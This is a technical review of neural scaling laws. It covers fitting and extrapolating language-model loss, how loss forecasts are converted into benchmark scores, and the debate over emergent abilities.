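The warmup is an initial period of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In Kaplan et al. it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should train in total, so these models needed extra text to get past it. This made a very small model trained on a lot of text look like the best choice at low compute, and the best model size therefore seemed to grow very fast as compute increased.

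These mistakes did little harm to the loss forecast. In the reproduction, the long warmup and poor tuning made small models look worse than they should, while the uncounted compute made them seem to use less compute than they did. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute was almost the same before and after the corrections. This may partly explain why the loss trend held up so well for GPT-3 while the advice on model size was wrong.

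### Tuning the small models

The last row of the table is about hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as learning rate and batch size. Porian and colleagues found that tuning them lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 nats but made little difference to larger ones. If the small models are poorly tuned, the curve falls too steeply and the forecast tends to be too optimistic.

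A loss forecast can fail if the small models it is based on are tuned too little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. They varied how many configurations (combinations of settings) they tried at each scale. With 4 configurations, no law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. With 64, a law emerged but extrapolated poorly. The forecast became accurate only with 256.

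The reason is that good settings are rare in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. Four random tries therefore have only a 28% chance of including one that good. At 134 million parameters the share was 28.1%, which raises the chance to 73%. (Even 0.1 bits is a generous margin for fitting a curve.)

Such a search is feasible because small models take little compute to train. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But many published laws are based on far fewer configurations per size, and a forecaster who sees only the final losses can't tell how well each model was tuned.

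Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time, so the counting problem behind Kaplan et al.'s error about model size need not make a loss forecast wrong. According to Porian and colleagues, learning-rate decay hardly affects the best split of compute between model size and training data, but adding it cut the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' loss forecasts by 98%.

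### Two fits to the same runs

The fitted constants can be wrong even when the models are well trained. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although their other two analyses gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 data points from the position and color of the dots in one of the paper's charts, dropped five outliers and refitted the formula, which gave a ratio consistent with 20.

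The original fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed. The published exponent β was also rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The stated uncertainty was far too small, because a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

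The problem would have been hard to notice from forecasts near the data. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the original constants (before rounding) and the corrected ones both give a loss of 2.53 nats. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.79 nats and the corrected ones give 1.88.

The choice of training runs can cause a similar problem. Many researchers fit their laws to models that were all trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α and β are both 0.35 and every model has 20 tokens per parameter. Then A = 500 with B = 2,000 gives the same losses as A = 800 with B = 1,144, so more runs at that ratio wouldn't show which pair is right. But for a model with a billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the two pairs give losses that differ by 0.12 nats.

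Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this weakness affects several common formulas, including that of Kaplan et al., whenever the exponents are close. They also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. Sets of runs that varied size and text more independently gave better predictions in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published studies whose designs they could check, 13 had too little variety in the ratio of tokens to parameters by their criterion. Most of the 13 fell only slightly short, so their fits determine the separate effects of size and text poorly but are not useless.

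### Is there a floor?

Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from different values of E. Two more invented curves, both fitted to losses at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, show how much E matters over a long extrapolation. One has a floor of 1.5 nats, and the loss above it shrinks by about 21% with each tenfold increase in compute. The other has no floor, and the whole loss shrinks by about 10% each time.

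| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with a floor of 1.5 | Loss with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| 10²² (measured) | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 10²⁶ (forecast) | 1.88 | 1.63 |

Within the measured range, loss curves with and without a floor differ by 0.02 nats, which slightly worse tuning of one model could easily hide. But reaching a loss of 1.80 takes about 10²⁵ FLOPs if there is no floor and about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, if there is one.

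Scaling laws with a floor generally fit real data better. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted curves to six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times larger. Leaving it out also explains part of the gap between the exponent of 0.057 for loss against compute in Kaplan et al. (before their batch-size correction) and the 0.155 to 0.178 that follows from the Hoffmann formula. The larger exponents describe only the loss above the floor. When Pearce and Song fitted a law without a floor to their artificial results, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

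The floor's height is much less certain. The original Hoffmann fit put it at 1.69 nats, the refit at 1.82, and a version of the refit that kept the five outliers at 1.89, all from the same set of experiments. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs, again with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws gave similar predictions near the data, but their floors and long-range forecasts varied widely. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the loss has visibly begun to level off.

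This uncertainty can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place a standard component, the normalization layer. The design that was worse over the measured range appeared to overtake the other eventually when each had its own estimated floor, but it never caught up when both shared a floor.

Some researchers doubt that loss must have a floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on code. The Hoffmann formula gave a clearly positive floor, while a more flexible one gave a floor near zero. The paper argues that a long enough passage appears only once in a finite dataset, so what follows it is fully determined. That argument seems weak for new text, where the same passage could continue in several ways.

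The floor cannot be higher than the lowest loss any model has already reached. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the extrapolated floor for one test set is 0.593 bits per byte of text, and the best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, further improvement can remove only about 7% of that model's loss. The researchers also repeated their analysis with the floor set at Kimi-K2-Base's loss, a sensible precaution because the estimate is so uncertain.

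### Does the curve keep its shape?

A fitted loss trend often continues to hold when extrapolated over moderate distances. Porian and colleagues trained a model with about three times the compute of their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.94 nats fell on the predicted trend. This worked only for their tuned models, and curves fitted to their other set-ups extrapolated poorly. The successful test by Lourie and colleagues covered about an eightfold increase in model size.

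The trend shows signs of bending over wider ranges of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines, on log-log axes, to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range and got a different projection from each. The bend suggests that the best model size at very high compute may be even smaller than their rule implies.

The formula is also only approximate. In it, the benefit of more text is the same for every model size, but when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each size in the Hoffmann data separately, the exponent for text ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D had roughly half the formula's squared error on held-out runs. But that test was mostly interpolation, and a flexible method that does well between data points may do badly beyond them.

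*Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which model size and the amount of training text interact, as they do in Kaplan et al. On one large set of runs, the new formula had about half the error of the Hoffmann formula inside the fitted range. Far outside that range, the Hoffmann formula's error was about three times larger than inside it, and the new formula's error was almost the same as Hoffmann's. A better fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence for a better long-range forecast.

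### The same text and the same recipe

The advice to scale model size and training text together has held up well on different data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on other datasets, the exponent for model size was 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on computer code. The loss itself depends much more on the data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) fitted the Hoffmann formula to about 700 runs with different mixtures of ordinary web text and text written by other models. The estimated floor on the loss changed with the mixture and was lowest for one third rephrased high-quality text and two thirds web text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) writes the floor as a function of both the training text and the test text. A developer who changes the data between the small runs and the large one therefore needs to fit a new curve.

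The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also has to stay the same, or the units of the loss change. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 nats per token and an average token covers 4 bytes of text. With a tokenizer that averages 4.5 bytes per token, equally good predictions would give a loss of 2.25. Dividing each loss by the average number of bytes per token makes the two losses comparable, which is why some researchers report bits per byte.

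Changes to the training recipe can also alter the exponents. When Barkeshli and colleagues changed how a network's initial values and learning rates scale with its width, the exponent for the best model size fell to about 0.42 in their small models. This would mean that training text should grow faster than model size. They call this evidence preliminary, but if it holds for large models, even the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is specific to one way of training.

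### Repeating the data

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that the Hoffmann formula assumes a model sees every token only once. This assumption gets harder to satisfy as models grow. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' first analysis, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion. A developer with 20 trillion tokens of good text would have to train the larger model on them almost eleven times.

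Up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, according to a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, as summarized in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). Further passes helped less and less, with meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40. If a forecaster enters the total number of tokens, including repeats, as D, the formula will count the fortieth pass as new text and predict too low a loss.

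One remedy is to replace D with the amount of new text that would be equally useful. This number is smaller than D and approaches a ceiling as the text is repeated more times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the formula itself needs to change, because it adds separate penalties for model size and amount of text, whereas with repeated text the effect of one depends on the other. Their formula links the two and fits experiments with repeated text substantially better.

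### Why do power laws appear at all?

Many explanations start from power laws in language. Under Zipf's law, for example, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often. If a model learns common patterns first, the remaining patterns are increasingly rare, and learning each one lowers the loss by less. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) works out the assumptions needed to derive a scaling law from word frequencies. The intermediate steps concern how fast new words appear as a text grows and how the unpredictability of a passage grows with its length.

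*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* goes further and predicts the exponent for text. The argument has three steps:

- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−p). A model can learn a link only if it stands out from random noise, which shrinks as 1/√D. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2p)).
- The next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text becomes usable. The remaining uncertainty falls toward its limit as n^(−q).
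- Together, these make the loss above the floor fall as D^(−q/(2p)).

Both p and q are properties of the text, so the prediction has no adjustable parameters, although the researchers had to use trained models to measure q. It was 0.325 for children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The theory assumes that a model quickly learns whatever is within its usable distance, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

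Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to a randomly chosen linked neighbor. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law. The loss of a two-layer transformer trained to predict the next point still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data. Power laws fitted the loss better than exponential curves did, with about 7 times less squared error for model size and 24 times less for data.

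The data did affect how steep the curves were. The exponent for model size was about 1.0 for both the random walks and artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it. It was 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. So a power law may be a general result of learning to predict sequences, with an exponent that depends on what the model is learning. Neither theory yet shows where a large model's curve will bend, since one covers only the effect of limited text and the other rests on experiments with very small networks.

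## How is a predicted loss turned into a predicted benchmark score?

In the two-step method, forecasters turn a predicted loss into a predicted score with a second curve, which they fit to models whose loss and score they already know. In the one-step method, they skip the loss and fit a curve from training compute straight to the score. Each method has produced some forecasts within a point of the true score and others that missed by more than ten points.

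### From scale to loss to score

Forecasters first predict the loss from the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, usually with the Hoffmann formula, L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β. L can be the loss on general text, but many forecasters prefer the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. To measure it, they give the model a question such as "What do bees collect from flowers?" followed by the correct answer, "nectar", and record the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. They usually express this loss per byte of the answer. They must fit E, A, B, α and β separately for each benchmark.

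The second step converts the loss into a score with a sigmoid:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

A model with a very high loss gets a score of b, which should be close to chance, and a model with a very low loss gets a + b. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between these limits, and k sets how steep the curve is there. As an invented example, a four-option test might have b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L₀ = 1.0:

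| Task loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 28.6% |
| 1.2 | 33.9% |
| 1.1 | 45.2% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 79.8% |
| 0.8 | 91.1% |

The loss falls by 0.1 from each row to the next, but the score rises by only 5 points at the top of the table and by 17 in the middle.

Data for the sigmoid take less compute to collect than data for the first step. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, point out that a single training run produces many checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through), each with both a loss and a score. For the first step, each data point usually takes a whole training run.

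### Why models with equal loss tend to have equal scores

The second step works only if the loss largely determines the score, whatever the size of the model and however long it trained. *LLMs on the Line* tested a closely related claim with more than 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers changed one part of the training set-up at a time and compared each model's loss on general text with its task loss on nine benchmarks, including MMLU. The two losses followed a power law once each was measured from its own floor:

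L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference to this curve. The tokenizer generally made little difference, and so did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network. But changing the training text shifted the whole curve. The researchers conclude that two models trained on the same text to a similar loss will perform about equally well on benchmarks, even if the rest of their training differed.

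This is good evidence for the link between general loss and task loss, but predicting a benchmark score takes another step, from task loss to score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the Mamba models never scored above chance, even though their task loss followed the power law as closely as it did on other tests.

One reason is that accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.0 on the correct answer and 1.1 on the most tempting wrong one, so it picks the correct answer. Another model has a loss of 0.9 on the correct answer and 0.8 on the wrong one. Its task loss is lower, but it gets the question wrong. Over thousands of questions such differences may average out, and the sigmoid relies on this happening in the same way for small and large models.

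The correspondence also fails when the training text changes. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile, a large text collection, moved models onto a slightly different curve. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, improved steadily on general questions but stayed near chance on code and mathematics. A sigmoid fitted to models trained on plenty of code would greatly overestimate these models' scores on code. Very early checkpoints are unreliable too, because models with a high loss often lie off the curve.

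### How a small error in the loss grows

An error in the predicted loss passes through the sigmoid, which can make it much larger. The invented curve above is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75σ(10(1.0 − L))

where σ is the sigmoid. If the predicted loss is 1.00 and the true loss turns out to be 1.02, the forecast is 62.5% and the true score is 58.8%. An error of 2% in the loss has become an error of nearly 4 points in the score. At the midpoint the slope of the curve is a × k / 4, or 1.9 points for every 0.01 of loss. Near a loss of 0.6 the curve is almost flat, and the same error of 0.02 changes the score by only 0.3 points.

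The sigmoid itself can also be wrong. Small models usually lie on its flat lower part, which makes it hard to estimate how steep the middle will be. Suppose all the small models have losses between 1.3 and 1.5. Over that range, a curve with k = 9 and L₀ = 0.956 stays within about 0.3 points of the original, which is less than the noise on most benchmarks. But at a loss of 1.0 it gives 55.2% instead of 62.5%, so a forecaster who predicted the loss perfectly could still miss the score by about 7 points.

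### Forecasting an average over many benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used the two-step method to forecast the average error rate (the share of wrong answers) over 17 benchmarks. They used the loss on C4 instead of a task loss, and an exponential curve instead of a sigmoid:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

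A model with a very high loss has an error rate of about ε. As the loss falls, the error rate drops faster and faster. The curve doesn't level off at low loss as a sigmoid would, although the floor on the loss sets a lowest possible error rate.

They fitted this curve to six models with 11 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total to train. The main target was a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six combined. They ran the test on three collections of web text, and the forecasts of the average error rate were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true value. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, far more than usual for its size, the forecast was off by 3.6%.

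Forecasts for single benchmarks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% of the true value, depending on the training text. If the true error rate is 30%, a miss of 80% is 24 points. The average is easier to forecast, presumably because misses in opposite directions partly cancel. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 benchmarks from a set of 46, keeping only those where at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above chance, so the small models already showed some ability on every test.

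The score forecast also needed larger models than the loss forecast. Five models with at most 411 million parameters were enough to predict the target's loss to within 0.7%. But when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the score curve, the error of their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model accounts for about nine tenths of the compute in the fit.

### Forecasting single benchmarks

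Meta forecast Llama 3's score on a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge. It related training compute to the loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss to accuracy with a sigmoid. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this result as preliminary and estimate that it required at least 5% of the target model's compute. The method also covered only models that divide their training compute optimally between model size and amount of text, whereas most recent models train on much more text than that.

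Bhagia and colleagues aimed to forecast scores on eight benchmarks with less compute. They trained a ladder of 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute for the smaller target and 1.3% for the larger one.

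They fitted the loss formula to the 16 finished models and the sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints. They also added an artificial point with a loss of zero and a perfect score, to stop the sigmoid from going astray on noisy benchmarks. A model's answer to a question was the option with the lowest loss per byte. (In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, but models can't do this reliably until they have several billion parameters.)

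| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
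| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The mean error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. Predictions for the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points, while those for the other four were off by 6.9 points on average.

On ARC-Challenge, two errors made the predicted score too low. The predicted loss was too high by 7% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one, and the sigmoid would have given too low a score even with the true loss. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was off by 12% and 19%, yet the predicted scores were off by only 3 to 4 points, so the sigmoid must be fairly flat in that region. A forecaster who checks only the final score could easily overlook a loss error this large.

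Shrinking the ladder to 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute raised the prediction error on MMLU from 1.3% of the true score to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved predictions more than training the existing sizes for longer.

Bhagia and colleagues also looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts will fail. They measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. This noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the sigmoid step for the smaller target across ten benchmarks. These were the eight above plus two that they had excluded because scores didn't rise steadily. Without WinoGrande, one of the excluded two, the same figures give a correlation of only about 0.3, so noise in the loss is a weak warning sign for the benchmarks that the ladder was meant to forecast.

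### Which loss to use

Bhagia and colleagues repeated the forecasts with other designs. Averaging their errors over the eight benchmarks, as a percentage of the true score, gives a somewhat surprising ranking:

| Design | 7B target | 13B target |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, with task loss | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Two steps, with loss on C4 | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Two steps, with a loss that includes wrong answers | 8.2% | 7.9% |
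| One step, straight to the score | 6.8% | 7.1% |

Accuracy depends on the wrong answers too, and including them in the loss made the sigmoid fit better on some benchmarks. But this loss was harder to extrapolate, and accuracy was more sensitive to it. On MMLU, the error was 18% for the smaller target and 20% for the larger one.

The general loss on C4 had the lowest average error, mainly because its predictions were far more accurate on the two ARC benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues still preferred the task loss because it was the most accurate on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. That priority is reasonable, but they could tell which loss predicted MMLU best only after they had the target models' scores. Someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet has to choose a loss without them.

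Combining many losses may predict a benchmark score better than using any single one. Li and colleagues argue that a benchmark like MMLU requires several abilities at once, such as remembering facts and reasoning. They therefore measure the loss on each of more than 200 sets of validation text, weight these losses differently for each benchmark, and put the weighted sum into the sigmoid. Their predictions had a low error on all 14 benchmarks they tried. They predict the weighted sum itself from model size and the mix of training data. Including the mix partly avoids the problem that a change of training text shifts the curve.

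### Borrowing the score curve from other models

If all the small models score near chance, a developer can't fit a sigmoid to their scores. One solution is to fit it to the scores of existing, stronger models. Will Held and Marin, an open project that trains language models, did this in 2026 for Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's published description of one of these models, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs even while the probability of the correct answer improves smoothly.

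The Delphi forecast covers MMLU, HumanEval (a set of Python programming problems) and GSM8K. The first step extrapolates the log-probability of the answer options for MMLU, and the loss per byte for HumanEval and GSM8K, where the model has to write out an answer. The second step converts these into scores using a sigmoid fitted to a pool of outside models. Held and the Marin community registered the loss forecast before the largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run.

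The 0.2% is an error in the loss and can't be read as the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts. The outside models provide the middle and upper parts of the sigmoid, which the small Delphi models can't, but they trained on different text. That is the condition under which *LLMs on the Line* found that the link between losses shifts. Using the loss on the benchmark's own answers should reduce the problem, since it already reflects much of what a model has learned about the subject. It can't remove differences in how often wrong answers look better than the right one. (Similar differences arise when forecasters fit a single curve to models from several developers.)

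### From compute straight to the score

OpenAI used a one-step forecast for GPT-4, which it fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the formula for a group of HumanEval problems as

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. Because the formula averages logarithms, hard problems count more than they would in an ordinary average. With pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems, the ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. Forecasting the average logarithm is therefore different from forecasting the overall score, which was 67.0% for GPT-4.

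A problem that a model never solves has a pass rate of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore needed problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on smaller models' results. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

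The report also describes a task on which extending a smooth curve through the smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The task, hindsight neglect, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether a bet was a good decision given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

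*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple from December 2025, applies nearly the same formula to a whole benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance performance is 0. Unlike OpenAI's formula, this one uses the logarithm of the average score rather than the average of the logarithms, so it can include problems that no model solves.

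For example, suppose Q is 0.30 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 0.50 at 10²¹. Then −log Q falls from 1.20 to 0.69, a factor of 0.576. Two more tenfold increases in compute reduce −log Q to 0.40 and then 0.23, so Q is 0.67 at 10²² FLOPs and 0.79 at 10²³. On a four-option test, these four values of Q correspond to scores of 47.5%, 62.5%, 75.3% and 84.6%. With less compute, Q would be 0.12 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 0.03 at 10¹⁸. The curve is S-shaped like a sigmoid but has only two constants.

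The researchers fitted the formula to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The error on LBPP, a programming benchmark, was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the true score. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a mean error of 2.5 points.

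The formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute, so benchmarks with wrong official answers need a version with a lower ceiling. It also assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. For other ratios, the researchers replace the right-hand side with A / N^α + B / D^β, which is the Hoffmann formula without its floor. This version had a mean error of 1.8 points on held-out models trained with more than 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs or on 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiments. Another version predicts the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds, with a mean error of 2.8 points.

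### Is one step better than two?

The two direct comparisons of one-step and two-step forecasts disagree. Krajewski and colleagues tested both on their own models and found a mean error of 1.5 points for the simple one-step formula. Their two-step forecasts had mean errors of 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to score and 4.7 with a sigmoid. They attribute the difference between the methods to the second step amplifying errors in the predicted loss. Bhagia and colleagues found the two-step method slightly better on average, and their one-step fit failed on CommonsenseQA.

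The number of constants is probably part of the explanation. Bhagia and colleagues made their one-step formula by merging the Hoffmann formula with the sigmoid, which left seven constants to fit to 16 finished models. They couldn't use the checkpoints, which had supplied most of the data for the two-step version. The Apple formula has two constants, fitted to more training runs.

The two studies also extrapolate over very different distances. The largest model in the OLMo ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the two targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much. The Apple study extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of its largest fitted run. Its low errors are therefore not evidence that a one-step forecast would work from a ladder that uses as little compute as OLMo's.

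A good fit between loss and score doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In the Apple experiments, sigmoids fitted to several measures of loss or probability explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy, but the two-step forecasts were still worse. The second curve can predict scores accurately from known losses and still be of little use if the loss forecast is slightly off.

The one-step method is easier to use because it needs only the scores and the training compute. It works directly on benchmarks where a model writes code or a numerical answer. The two-step method needs the probabilities the model gives to each token, and for written answers the forecaster also has to choose a text on which to measure the loss. But it lets the forecaster see which step went wrong and fit the score curve to checkpoints or outside models.

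Two-step forecasts help most on hard benchmarks, where the task loss may improve long before the score does. While scores are near zero, a one-step fit has almost no trend to extrapolate. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a sigmoid from compute to accuracy under-forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9% by 12 points, even when they fitted it to models with up to a tenth of that model's compute. The Apple study also found that one-step forecasts become reliable only above a certain level of compute, which varies by benchmark.

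The Gadre, OLMo, Delphi and Apple forecasts are all for models before post-training, so a developer who wants to forecast the released model has to estimate the effect of post-training separately.

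## Why do some benchmarks not follow a predictable curve?

On hard benchmarks, small models often score at chance, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. On others, scores jump, fluctuate or fall as models grow. Researchers disagree about how much of this unpredictability comes from the models and how much from how benchmarks score their answers.

Scores near the floor can make a forecast unreliable. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs answers 1 of 1,000 questions correctly and a model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs answers 3 correctly. A sigmoid through these two points predicts a score of 20% at 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the second model had happened to answer 5 correctly, the prediction would be 76%.

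Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which actually scored 12%.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. On a plot of score against compute, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. In the GPT-3 family, the ability to add and subtract three-digit numbers appeared at 13 billion parameters, and the ability to do sums with four or five digits appeared only at 175 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion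 scored clearly above chance.

The model size at which performance jumps can vary between model families, even on the same task. On one set of arithmetic problems, performance jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower such thresholds.

A benchmark score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. This happened with Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's design caused its poor score, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, then scored above chance without that change.

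Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules partly explained the sudden jumps in scores. For six emergent tasks from BIG-bench, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores weren't improving. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also thought that the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since some of the jumps were on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly right.

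### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the benchmark gives credit only when all of them are right, then

accuracy ≈ pⁿ

This treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps. For an answer of ten tokens:

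| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 per token has improved a lot, but its score has barely risen. The next two improvements are much smaller, yet they add 24 and 25 points. The size of the test also matters. With 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will score zero about nine times out of ten, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all.

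Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict marking but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified on BIG-bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

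A smooth curve may underlie a jump in benchmark scores, and a forecaster could extend that curve and convert the result into a score, much as in the two-step method.

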